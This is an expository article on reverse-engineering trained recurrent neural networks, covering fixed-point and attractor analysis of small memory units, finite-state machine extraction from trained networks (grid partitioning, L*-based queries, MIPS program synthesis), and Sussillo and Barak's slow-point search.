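# Reverse-engineering trained recurrent neural networks

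## Trained recurrent networks and why their weights do not explain them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose connections form loops. It takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, the vector of its units' activities, from each time step to the next. Engineers have built RNNs for speech recognition, translation and other tasks that require memory. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, and *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics* (2020) lists working memory, decision making, timing and motor control among the functions they have studied this way.

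The connection weights of a recurrent network are usually set by an algorithm that adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Anyone can then read the weights, but they do not explain how the network performs its task. Reverse-engineering is the attempt to explain how it does.

### The equations

Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the state of a system as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without any need for the full history. In a simple RNN with N units, the state is a list of N numbers, h. In discrete time the network updates it by the rule

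h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + B u(t) + b)

z(t) = C h(t) + c

Here u is the input and z is the output. Each unit sums the activities of all the units, weighted by its row of the recurrent matrix W, then adds the weighted input and a constant b. It passes the result through a nonlinear function φ, commonly the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The readout C turns the state into the output. The same W acts at every step, and without the term W h(t) the network would have no memory.

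Models of brain circuits more often use continuous time:

τ dx/dt = −x + W φ(x) + B u

z = C φ(x)

*Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak's 2013 study of trained networks, uses this form with the time constant τ set to 1. The term −x is a leak that makes activity decay to zero when there is no input or feedback. A computer simulates the equation in small steps of length Δt, which gives x(t+Δt) = (1−α) x(t) + α(W φ(x(t)) + B u(t)), with α = Δt/τ. So in practice the continuous network is also a discrete one, in which every unit keeps a fixed fraction, 1−α, of its old value at each step.

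Gated networks make that fraction variable. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) gives the update rule for the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as h(t+1) = s ⊙ h(t) + (1−s) ⊙ tanh(B u(t) + r ⊙ W h(t)), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates s and r are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the present input and the previous state. Where s is near 1, a unit holds its value and new input has little effect on it. Where r is near 0, the other units' past activity drops out of the proposed new value. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network has a second vector, the cell state, with separate gates for erasing it, writing to it and reading from it. Al Mubasher and Awad define the state of an LSTM as both the output activities and the cell state, so an analysis of the output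 activities alone would miss half of it.

### What training leaves open

A typical training procedure measures the squared difference between z(t) and a target output, sums it over time and examples, and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the sum. The target does not include the hidden state, so any internal arrangement that produces the right outputs scores equally well. As Sussillo and Barak explain, the training algorithm specifies what function to perform but not how to perform it. The Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a page on Barak's research site, compares this to biology, where one can roughly know the laws of evolution without understanding a particular organism.

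The architecture only slightly narrows down how a trained network might work. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) cites earlier proofs that an RNN with enough units can approximate any dynamical system. Researchers have also found many networks that perform the same task equally well but differ internally.

By contrast, the weights of a network designed by hand can have a plain meaning. John Hopfield's associative memory of 1982 stores patterns of +1 and −1 by a formula. The weight between units i and j is the sum of the products of their values in the stored patterns, divided by the number of units N, or W(i,j) = (1/N) Σ ξ(i) ξ(j), summed over patterns ξ. Each weight is therefore positive if its two units agree in most of the stored patterns. If the network starts in one of the patterns, the weighted sum at each unit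 consists of that unit's correct value plus some interference from the other patterns. As long as the interference is small, the unit keeps its sign. UCSD's *Notes and Graphics Associative Memory* shows that the same sum also corrects a small fraction of wrong entries, so the network completes a damaged pattern. Al Mubasher and Awad give the scheme's limit as roughly 0.14 N patterns.

A trained network has no such formula, and knowing the task does not substitute for one. In an experiment by Vecoven and colleagues, the outcome depended on the training examples as much as on the task. They gave networks sequences of 400 random numbers, flagged five of them, and asked for those five at the end. When the flagged numbers could fall anywhere, GRU and LSTM networks learned the task almost perfectly, with mean squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.0003. When none fell in the last 200 steps, both did about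 as badly as a network that always answers zero. Yet every sequence of the second kind could also have occurred in the first set, so weights that handle them must exist. Vecoven and colleagues ran only three seeds, for 30,000 training steps each, and longer training might have found such weights. Still, one cannot infer from the architecture and the task alone which solution, if any, a training run has reached.

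### A memory with one unit

A single unit is enough to show what an explanation looks like. Take

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)).

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) analysed this unit as a device for storing one bit, using a general weight w instead of 2.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. With zero input, the fixed points are the three solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0, about +0.957 and about −0.957. Each step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point by approximately the slope of the update there, 2(1−h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so the unit moves away from 0 after any small displacement. A state of 0.01 becomes 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.08, and reaches 0.951 after nine steps. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a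 sixth of its size at each step and the unit returns to the fixed point.

The two outer points are therefore attractors, stable states to which nearby trajectories converge, while 0 is unstable. Every positive starting state ends at +0.957 and every negative one at −0.957, so the sign of h is the stored bit. These two ranges of starting states are the attractors' basins.

A one-step input pulse flips the bit if it carries the state across zero. When the state is +0.957, the unit computes tanh(1.915 + u), which is negative only if u is below −1.915.

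| Pulse | Before | After the pulse | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 0.957 | 0.724 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| u = −3 | 0.957 | −0.795 | −0.920 | −0.951 | −0.956 |

Weaker inputs can also flip the bit if they last. A constant negative input moves the upper attractor down and the unstable fixed point up. The two merge and vanish when the slope at the attractor reaches 1, at h = 0.707 and u = −0.533. Bengio and colleagues state the general result that, for any w above 1, an input smaller in magnitude than some threshold cannot change the sign, however long it lasts. At u = −0.5 the unit settles near +0.80 and stays there, but at u = −0.6 its state turns negative at the twelfth step.

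This works only if the weight exceeds 1. Vecoven and colleagues prove that a slightly more general unit has a single resting state at zero when its self-connection is 1 or less. When the self-connection is above 1, the unit has two resting states for a limited range of inputs around zero. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points as a parameter varies. Pitchfork bifurcations also occur in larger networks. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) tracks a network's fixed points during learning and finds that, early on, the point at zero loses its stability and gives rise to two new attractors.

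The slope of 0.17 makes training harder. Ten steps after an input has set the bit, the effect of a small change in the original state has shrunk by a factor of 0.17 to the tenth power, to about two parts in a hundred million. Gradient-based training relies on that derivative. Bengio and colleagues show that whenever a network holds a bit robustly against noise, the training signal that reaches back to the event that set the bit fades exponentially with elapsed time.

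### Stability with more than one unit

For N units, the slope becomes the Jacobian J, an N-by-N matrix whose entry (i,j) is the derivative of unit i's next value with respect to unit j's current value. Linearisation replaces the network near a fixed point with the linear system δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t), where δ is a small displacement from that point. An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only stretches or shrinks a displacement, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe displacements that rotate as they grow or shrink.

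In discrete time, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 and unstable if any has a magnitude above 1. In continuous time, where the Jacobian gives a rate of change, it is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, or the largest real part is exactly 0, the linear system alone does not determine stability. The convention matters when comparing papers, since an eigenvalue of 0.5 means decay in discrete time and growth in continuous time. The continuous counterpart of the one-unit memory, dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), has eigenvalue +1 at zero and about −0.83 at its two attractors. The eigenvalue also determines the speed of decay. *Learning shapes cortical dynamics to enhance integration of relevant sensory input* computes the time constant of each decaying direction as −1 divided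 by the real part of its eigenvalue, so a small displacement from either attractor fades with a time constant of about 1.2 time units.

Two unconnected copies of the one-unit memory store two bits and have nine fixed points. Four are attractors, one for each combination of signs. The point (0, 0) repels in both directions. The point (0.957, 0) is a saddle, with eigenvalues 0.17 and 2, so nearby states converge along the first axis and diverge along the second. This saddle lies on the border between the basins of (+,+) and (+,−), and a nearby state first approaches it, then moves away towards one of those two attractors. Sussillo and Barak point out that trajectories from a large volume of state space, the space of all possible hidden states, can converge towards a saddle with one unstable direction and then split towards two different destinations. This makes saddles important wherever a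 network makes a choice.

### Why a large network resists reading

Two unconnected units are easy to understand because each can be studied alone. A trained network is harder, partly because of its size. Hundreds of units interact, and one of Sussillo and Barak's networks has 1,000 units, which allows up to a million recurrent weights.

The effect of a weight depends on the network's current state. In the continuous network the Jacobian is −I + W D, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each unit's gain, the slope of φ at its current activity. (Where the state variable is the firing rate instead of x, the order is D W, and *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* calls D the gain matrix.) A tanh unit has a gain of 1 when its output is 0 and about 0.08 when its output is 0.957, so the same weight transmits small changes about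 twelve times as strongly from a unit in the first state as from one in the second. In the one-unit memory, the single weight of 2 feeds back small displacements at twice their size near zero and at about a sixth of their size near the attractors.

Feedback compounds these effects because a change in one unit returns to it through all the others, and the gains along the way have shifted by then. Small differences in weights can also have large consequences. With a constant input of −0.5, the one-unit memory keeps a positive bit if its weight is 2 but loses it if its weight is 1.9, because the negative input needed to erase the bit has dropped in size to 0.46. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) describes the same hazard during training, where the weight of a single tanh unit falls gradually until a stable fixed point disappears and the output jumps to a distant attractor.

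A network can behave quite differently in different regions of state space, so a linear description that is accurate in one region may be useless in another. Researchers usually search numerically for fixed points, linearise the dynamics around each, and work out how trajectories pass between the regions.

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these trajectories from hundreds of dimensions to a few that they can plot. PCA subtracts the mean from the hidden states recorded during the task, then finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix. If a hundred units all rise and fall with one stored bit, the first component captures nearly all the variance, so one number can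 replace a hundred. Plots of the first two or three components are common in this field, but they can leave out directions that matter to the computation because the states vary little along them. In Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit memory network, the input pulses acted largely outside the first three components, so showing how a pulse switched the memory required plotting the input direction as a separate axis.

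### What counts as an explanation

*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recommends that researchers analyzing a trained network identify its representations, dynamics and connectivity, and draw testable predictions from them. This means stating which variables the network stores and where in state space, how each input changes them, how the readout turns them into the output, and what observation would prove the resulting explanation wrong.

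In the one-unit memory, the stored variable is the sign of h, and the readout depends only on that sign. An input that opposes the stored sign flips it if its size exceeds 1.915 for a single pulse or 0.533 for a sustained input. This account predicts that a sustained input of −0.5 will fail to flip a positive bit even after a thousand steps and that −0.6 will flip it in twelve. It also predicts that if the weight is lowered to 0.9, h should fade to zero whatever its sign. An experimenter could check each prediction in a minute, and any failure would refute the account.

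Finding a variable in the hidden state is only weak evidence that the network relies on it. For a few steps after a pulse of −1, the unit's value also depends on how long ago the pulse came, climbing from 0.724 to 0.895 to 0.946. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the hidden state, could recover this elapsed time, although the readout does not use it. To establish that a network relies on a variable, a researcher has to change the variable and see whether the output changes as predicted.

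## Extracting finite-state machines from trained networks (1992 to 2024)

The hidden state of the one-unit memory can take infinitely many values, but an explanation of the unit needs only two states, plus and minus. A finite-state machine is this kind of description. It has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. This section uses the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which also has a start state and a set of accepting states. A DFA reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if the DFA ends in an accepting state. The regular languages are the sets of strings that DFAs can recognise, such as the set of all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000.

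Like a DFA, an RNN trained to accept or reject strings computes each state from the previous state and the current symbol, so researchers have tried to extract the DFA it has learned. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) extracted complete machines from trained networks in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. Watrous and Kuhn demonstrated another extraction method at about the same time in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the work of Giles and his collaborators in the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

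### Cells as states

These early studies mostly used second-order networks, in which the weights multiply products of a unit's activity and an input:

S(i, t+1) = g( Σ W(i,j,k) S(j,t) I(k,t) ), summed over j and k

Here S(i,t) is the activity of unit i, and g maps the result into the range 0 to 1. At each step, one input I(k) is 1 and the others are 0, so each symbol in effect selects its own recurrent weight matrix.

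In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) extract a machine by first dividing each unit's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space of N units into q^N cells. Starting from the network's initial state, they feed in each symbol and record which cell the next hidden state lands in. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new state of the machine, accepting if the output unit is above 0.5. The hidden state that first landed in the cell represents it from then on. If a transition leads to a known cell, they record it and stop following that branch. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging states that accept exactly the same subsequent input strings.

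In the worked example, the network has two units and q is 3, which gives nine cells. Six of these become states, and the minimised machine accepts exactly the strings that do not contain 000.

The procedure relies on the hidden states of a well-trained network forming separate clusters. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tested it on a random 10-state DFA that they had not seen. A program generated the DFA and supplied 1,000 labelled strings. Three of four networks, with 6 or 10 units, learned to classify all the strings correctly. Extraction produced the same 10-state machine from one 10-unit network at q = 2 and from the 6-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4, and this machine matched the unknown DFA. Other values of q gave machines that were all different and usually very large.

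### Parity by hand

A network that tracks the parity of the 1s in a string makes the procedure easy to follow. It should accept a string if the number of 1s is even. A single second-order unit is enough:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) if the symbol is 0

h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) if the symbol is 1

The network accepts when h is positive. On a 0 it behaves like the one-unit memory without input, and on a 1 it also flips the sign. If h starts at 0.4, a single 0 takes it to 0.664 and a single 1 takes it to −0.664. The strings 00 and 11 give 0.869, while 01 and 10 give −0.869. The size of h depends only on the length of the string, and the sign depends only on whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

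With q = 2 the cells are the negative and the non-negative numbers. The start cell leads to itself on 0 and to the negative cell on 1, and the negative cell leads to itself on 0 and back to the start cell on 1. This is the correct two-state machine. Other partitions give other machines:

| Intervals (q) | States found | States after minimisation | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | all |
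| 2 | 2 | 2 | even number of 1s |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | even number of 1s |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | even number of 1s |

At q = 8, the values 0.4, 0.664 and 0.869 fall into three different accepting cells. Each leads to an accepting cell on 0 and a rejecting cell on 1, so minimisation merges them.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks that learn this task, defines the states without a grid. It assigns a state to each input sequence, and two sequences share a state if they lead to the same hidden vector, because every later symbol will then have the same effect on both. The strings 00 and 11 share a state. The strings 0 and 000 do not, since they give h = 0.664 and h = 0.940, but the difference shrinks with every further symbol because h approaches ±0.957, the stable fixed points of the one-unit memory.

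### Why a fixed partition fails

If the cells are too large, hidden states that would respond differently to later input fall into the same cell. The search follows only the first of them and wrongly assumes that the rest behave the same way, as happens at q = 1 in the parity example. Minimisation cannot correct this error because the extracted machine has already merged those hidden states into one state.

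The number of cells grows rapidly as they get smaller. A network with eight units has 256 cells when q = 2 and 100 million when q = 10. The search was still feasible for small networks because most cells remain empty. Omlin and Giles often extracted several different machines from one network, all of which classified the training strings correctly. They chose among them by increasing q from 2 and keeping the first machine that agreed with the training set, which in their experiments was also the smallest.

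They tested this rule on a random 10-state language with 25 eight-unit networks for each size of training set. The average error rates were as follows:

| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
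| 100 | 1,000 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

The smallest DFA usually classified new strings better than the network it came from. Omlin and Giles explain that the network's internal states become less stable as strings grow longer, while a DFA's states do not drift. This helps when the aim is to recover the grammar, but the DFA is a flawed explanation of the network because it omits the process that causes the network's errors.

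The fixed grid fails on larger networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) tested it with q = 2 on GRU networks trained on 10-state languages. The search had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Many of the partial machines had more than 60,000 states but covered almost none of the test strings of length 1,000.

Weiss and colleagues also tried k-means, which groups recorded hidden states into a chosen number of clusters, and allowed up to 100 clusters. On networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the extracted machines roughly handled three levels of nesting but also accepted some unbalanced strings. Both methods fix the partition before extraction begins and cannot correct it if it is too coarse.

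### Extraction by queries

Weiss and colleagues instead refine the partition during extraction, and only where the network's behaviour requires it. They build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it is not, requests a string that it misclassifies, called a counterexample. The method works as follows:

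1. L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry records whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, which one finds by running the network.
2. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. L* adds prefixes until every one-symbol extension of a listed prefix has the same row as some listed prefix. The table then defines a machine, the hypothesis.
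3. To answer the equivalence query, the program compares the hypothesis with an abstraction of the network, a machine made of cells like that of Omlin and Giles. The abstraction starts with a single cell. The program explores both machines in parallel and records which hypothesis state corresponds to each cell.
4. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. L* uses it to add a suffix to the table and builds a new hypothesis.
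5. If one cell corresponds to two hypothesis states, either the hypothesis or the partition is wrong. Some suffix must distinguish the two states, because L* proposes only minimal machines. The program appends this suffix to the strings that reached the cell and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on any of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the program splits the cell and restarts the comparison.
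6. Extraction ends when a comparison finishes without conflict or when time runs out. In either case the latest hypothesis is the result.

To split a cell, the program trains a support-vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each of these splits adds one cell, regardless of the number of units in the network. The first split instead divides the space along up to ten dimensions, because the method may otherwise accept a machine that is too small.

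For the parity network, L* first tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts the first two and rejects 1. Since 1 has a new row, L* adds it as a second prefix. The network then rejects 10 and accepts 11, which completes a hypothesis with two states, "even" and "odd".

The abstraction still has one cell. The starting value, 0.4, and the value after a 0, 0.664, both correspond to "even". The value after a 1, −0.664, corresponds to "odd" but lies in the same cell. The empty suffix already distinguishes the two states, and the network and the hypothesis classify all three strings the same way, so the error is in the partition. The first split is at −0.066, halfway between −0.664 and the mean of the other two values. The next comparison shows no conflict, and extraction ends after five membership queries and one split.

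### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training strings. They then limited extraction to 30 seconds for the random languages and 400 seconds for the four larger tasks.

| Language | Network and units per layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Tomita languages | GRU, 100 | correct machine in under 2 seconds each |
| 54 random languages with 5 or 10 states | GRU or LSTM, 50 to 500 | target language recovered in 36 cases |
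| Balanced parentheses among letters | GRU and LSTM, 50 | correct up to nesting depth 8 |
| Simple email addresses | LSTM, 100 | no usable machine |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | LSTM, 100 | 118 states, unfinished |
| JSON lists without nesting | GRU, 100 | 441 states, unfinished |

The Tomita languages are small benchmark languages over 0 and 1. Earlier extraction studies had also used them, including *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

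The email network classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method took only 1.6 seconds to find that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Within seconds, the method also found that the network accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. The network for the digit task also had perfect training and test scores. L* proposed the intended machine for that task after 9.5 seconds, but another 85 seconds of comparison showed that the network accepted "aca11", which lacks four of the five digits.

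The program checks each counterexample by running the network, so each one is a real disagreement between the hypothesis and the network. Every state in the final machine therefore reflects a difference in the network's behaviour, not an artefact of the partition. The 118-state machine agreed with the digit network on every training string and on at least 99.9% of sampled strings of each length. It describes the network accurately but is too large to explain much.

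The method can finish without conflict even when the machine and the network are not equivalent. In one of the 54 random-language runs, it accepted a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. Two networks that accept the same strings have the same minimal DFA even if they work differently inside, so a correct DFA describes what a network computes more than how its units compute it.

### From machines to code

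A simple rule can also be hard to recognize in a state table. The table for adding two binary numbers, for instance, lists states and transitions without identifying the carry. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, convert trained RNNs into short Python programs using a method they call MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis).

The method first searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly. The network has the form h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)) and y(t) = g(h(t)), where f and g are small feedforward networks. The search varies the number of hidden dimensions and the width and depth of f and g, training five networks from different random starting weights at each size.

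Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. If f is linear, with recurrent matrix W, input matrix V and readout U, then replacing h with Ah, W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and U with UA⁻¹ leaves every output the same for any invertible matrix A. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same outputs. MIPS picks one in which the hidden dimensions interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

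Simplification can change the program a lot. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers contains lines such as next_b = b−c−d−e+x+480. After simplification, the program passes each number along a chain of five variables and adds them up.

MIPS then makes the hidden states discrete. Its integer autoencoder fits a grid to them, so that each state is approximately Ak + b, where k is a list of integers and A and b are the same for all states. In one dimension, it finds the largest spacing that divides all the gaps between values. For example, the gaps between 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are multiples of 1.5, so these values become 1, 2, 4 and 5, with an offset of 0.2. In more dimensions, it applies the same idea to the areas or volumes that the points span.

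If the hidden states instead form 2^b clusters, MIPS treats them as encoding b bits. It tries every assignment of bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this search is practical only when b is small.

The functions f and g are now tables of integers or bits, and symbolic regression searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, MIPS compares a few standard ways of writing a Boolean function and keeps the shortest. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then searches all formulas of up to six symbols.

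For the parity of all bits seen so far, the result is a single line, next_a = a ^ b, where a is the stored bit, b is the input and ^ is exclusive or. For binary addition, the hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as an output bit a and a carry bit b. With input bits c and d, the program is:

next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b+c+d > 1

The program implements a ripple-carry adder, which adds binary numbers by the schoolbook method. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that it correctly adds numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network, and only tests support the claim that the network computes the same function.

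The RNNs had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when Michaud and colleagues ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from example lists in up to three attempts, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. This comparison is now only of historical interest. MIPS's success rate varied with the kind of regression a task required. It solved 17 of the 18 linear tasks and 10 of the 15 Boolean ones, but only 5 of the 27 that needed the general formula search. It could add binary numbers but not numbers in bases 3 to 7.

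Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks the hidden states almost form a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few wrong integers in the table, so no exact formula fits. Other networks compute with continuous quantities, such as those trained to output the most frequent number so far.

*Weights to Code* (2026) avoids the approximate rounding by introducing a Discrete Transformer, whose computation is discrete by design. It then extracts programs from this network by symbolic regression. This makes extraction more direct, but it does not help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

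### Counting and graded quantities

Extraction in this form assumes that the inputs are discrete symbols and that the hidden states fall into finitely many groups. A 1996 proof by Casey, cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), supports the second assumption by showing that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to match the target machine. Experiments with ordinary first-order networks are consistent with this. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) trained such networks only on short strings, and many then correctly classified every test string, up to length 1,000.

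*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* returns to clustering to build machines that produce an output string instead of accepting or rejecting the input. When hidden states in the same cluster have different next transitions, it uses the most common one and splits clusters to resolve the conflicts. Clustering also works on networks that predict sequences. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) trained an RNN on sequences in which the chunk ABCD recurred, converted its hidden states into symbols, and used a look-up table to decode the input perfectly from those symbols.

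The assumption fails when a network has learned a language that is not regular. Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that trained second-order networks can learn such languages, and that no finite machine is then equivalent to them. Pollack had earlier observed trained networks whose states formed fractal-like sets, which have structure at every scale and so no natural cell size.

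Balanced parentheses are the simplest case of a language that a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) cannot recognise, since matching them at any depth requires an unlimited count. When Weiss and colleagues extracted DFAs from networks trained on this language, almost every counterexample led to a DFA that handled one more level of nesting. This growing chain of states suggests that the networks were counting, but the GRU network eventually turned out to accept an unbalanced string, so it had not learned an ideal counter.

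One response is to extract a richer kind of machine, the tree automaton, which processes nested structures and can represent context-free grammars, including that of balanced parentheses. Barbot and colleagues used tree automata in 2021 to extract context-free grammars from RNNs, and *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues in this direction.

Another option is a weighted automaton, which replaces the single current state with a vector of numbers and gives each symbol a matrix. The value of a string x₁x₂…xₙ is αA(x₁)A(x₂)…A(xₙ)β, where α is the starting row vector, A(x) is the matrix for symbol x, and β is a column vector that reads out the result. Two dimensions are enough to count 1s without limit. The vector starts as α = (1, 0), a 0 leaves it unchanged, and a 1 multiplies it by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). After k 1s the vector is (1,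 k), and β reads out the second entry. The same method can add 1 for each opening parenthesis and subtract 1 for each closing one, but the unbalanced string ")(" also has a total of zero, so a recogniser must check that the count never becomes negative.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) lists clustering methods that extract weighted automata, and related methods for probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models. Its own method addresses the restriction to discrete inputs by learning lattice automata, which can handle infinite alphabets, including the vectors of floating-point numbers that many RNNs receive.

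Weighted automata can represent graded values, but only by making the state a continuous vector again, which loses much of the simplicity of a short list of states. When a network stores a quantity as a position along a continuous line of hidden states, those states do not form separate clusters, so any list of states depends on how finely the analyst divides the line.

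## Fixed points and slow points (2013 to 2021)

In fixed-point analysis, the analyst doesn't sort hidden states into cells, but looks for states that stay the same, or nearly the same, from one step to the next, and works out how the network behaves near each one. The fixed points of the one-unit memory are the solutions of a single equation, h = tanh(2h). A network of 1,000 units gives 1,000 coupled equations, which nobody can solve by hand. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak replaced the equations with a minimisation that a computer can run on a trained network.

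### The function q

With the input held constant, the continuous network has the form dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) = −x + W φ(x) + B u. F(x) is the velocity of the hidden state, so a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. At a small displacement δ from some state x*, the velocity is

F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + J δ + ½ δ F″(x*) δ + …

Here J is the Jacobian at x* and F″ contains the second derivatives. Linearisation drops everything after J δ. Sussillo and Barak consider this reasonable when J δ is larger than the terms on either side of it:

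|J δ| > |F(x*)|

|J δ| > |½ δ F″(x*) δ|

The first inequality sets a minimum size for the displacement and the second sets a maximum. At a fixed point the minimum is zero, so the linear description works right up to the point. If F(x*) is small but not zero, the description can still work in a ring-shaped region around x*. Such an x* is a slow point if the network hardly moves away from it in the time the task takes.

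Fixed points and slow points both have a low speed, so Sussillo and Barak search for low values of

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed, which is also the formula for the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else.

The main advantage of minimising q is that it finds saddles. Simulating the network forwards in time finds attractors, and simulating it backwards finds points that repel in all directions, because reversing time reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. A saddle has eigenvalues of both signs in either direction of time, so almost every trajectory eventually leaves it. Minimisation does not depend on these signs. Near a fixed point, F is approximately J δ, so q is approximately ½ δᵀJᵀJ δ, and JᵀJ never has negative eigenvalues. Both stable and unstable fixed points are therefore local minima of q.

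### A saddle in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second velocity is zero only where x₂ = x₁/2. On that line, the first velocity is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so the fixed points are (−1, −1/2), (0, 0) and (1, 1/2). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1). At the two outer points, both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. At the origin, the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle.

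A simulation that starts at (0.1, −0.1) comes within about 0.05 of the origin after 1.5 time units, then turns away and ends at (1, 1/2). This trajectory alone might suggest a saddle but would not show exactly where it is. Moving downhill on q from the same starting state leads to the origin itself, because both eigenvalues of JᵀJ there are positive (about 2.13 and 0.12). Sussillo and Barak started several minimisations from states on trajectories that passed near the saddle, and two of these minimisations converged to it.

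### Running the search

The gradient of q is JᵀF, so a standard optimiser can use it to minimise q. Sussillo and Barak used Matlab's general-purpose routine and supplied JᵀJ as an approximation to the second derivatives of q. The approximation is exact at a fixed point.

Because q can have many local minima, the one the optimiser finds depends on where it starts. Sussillo and Barak first ran each network on its task, then started the optimiser from states chosen at random from the trajectories. This concentrates the search on the parts of state space that the network uses. For the two tasks whose solutions involve isolated fixed points, they set the optimiser's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰.

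They classified a result as a fixed point if q fell to about the tolerance. If the optimiser settled at a higher value, they called it a ghost, a local minimum of q where the network slows down but does not stop. To collect slow points, they stopped each search as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff.

The analyst must also choose the input. For tasks with brief pulses, Sussillo and Barak set it to zero, since they wanted to know what the network does between pulses. For a task with a constant input, they kept that input in F, because each input value gives the network different fixed points.

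### Three bits in 1,000 units

Their first trained network had to store three bits. Each of three inputs sent pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and the matching output had to hold the sign of that input's latest pulse, regardless of the other two inputs. Engineers call a device that stores a bit this way a flip-flop.

The network had 1,000 units with random connections. The training algorithm, FORCE, changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network and so altered its dynamics. Sussillo and Barak drove the network through all possible transitions between memories and took 600 states from these trajectories as starting points.

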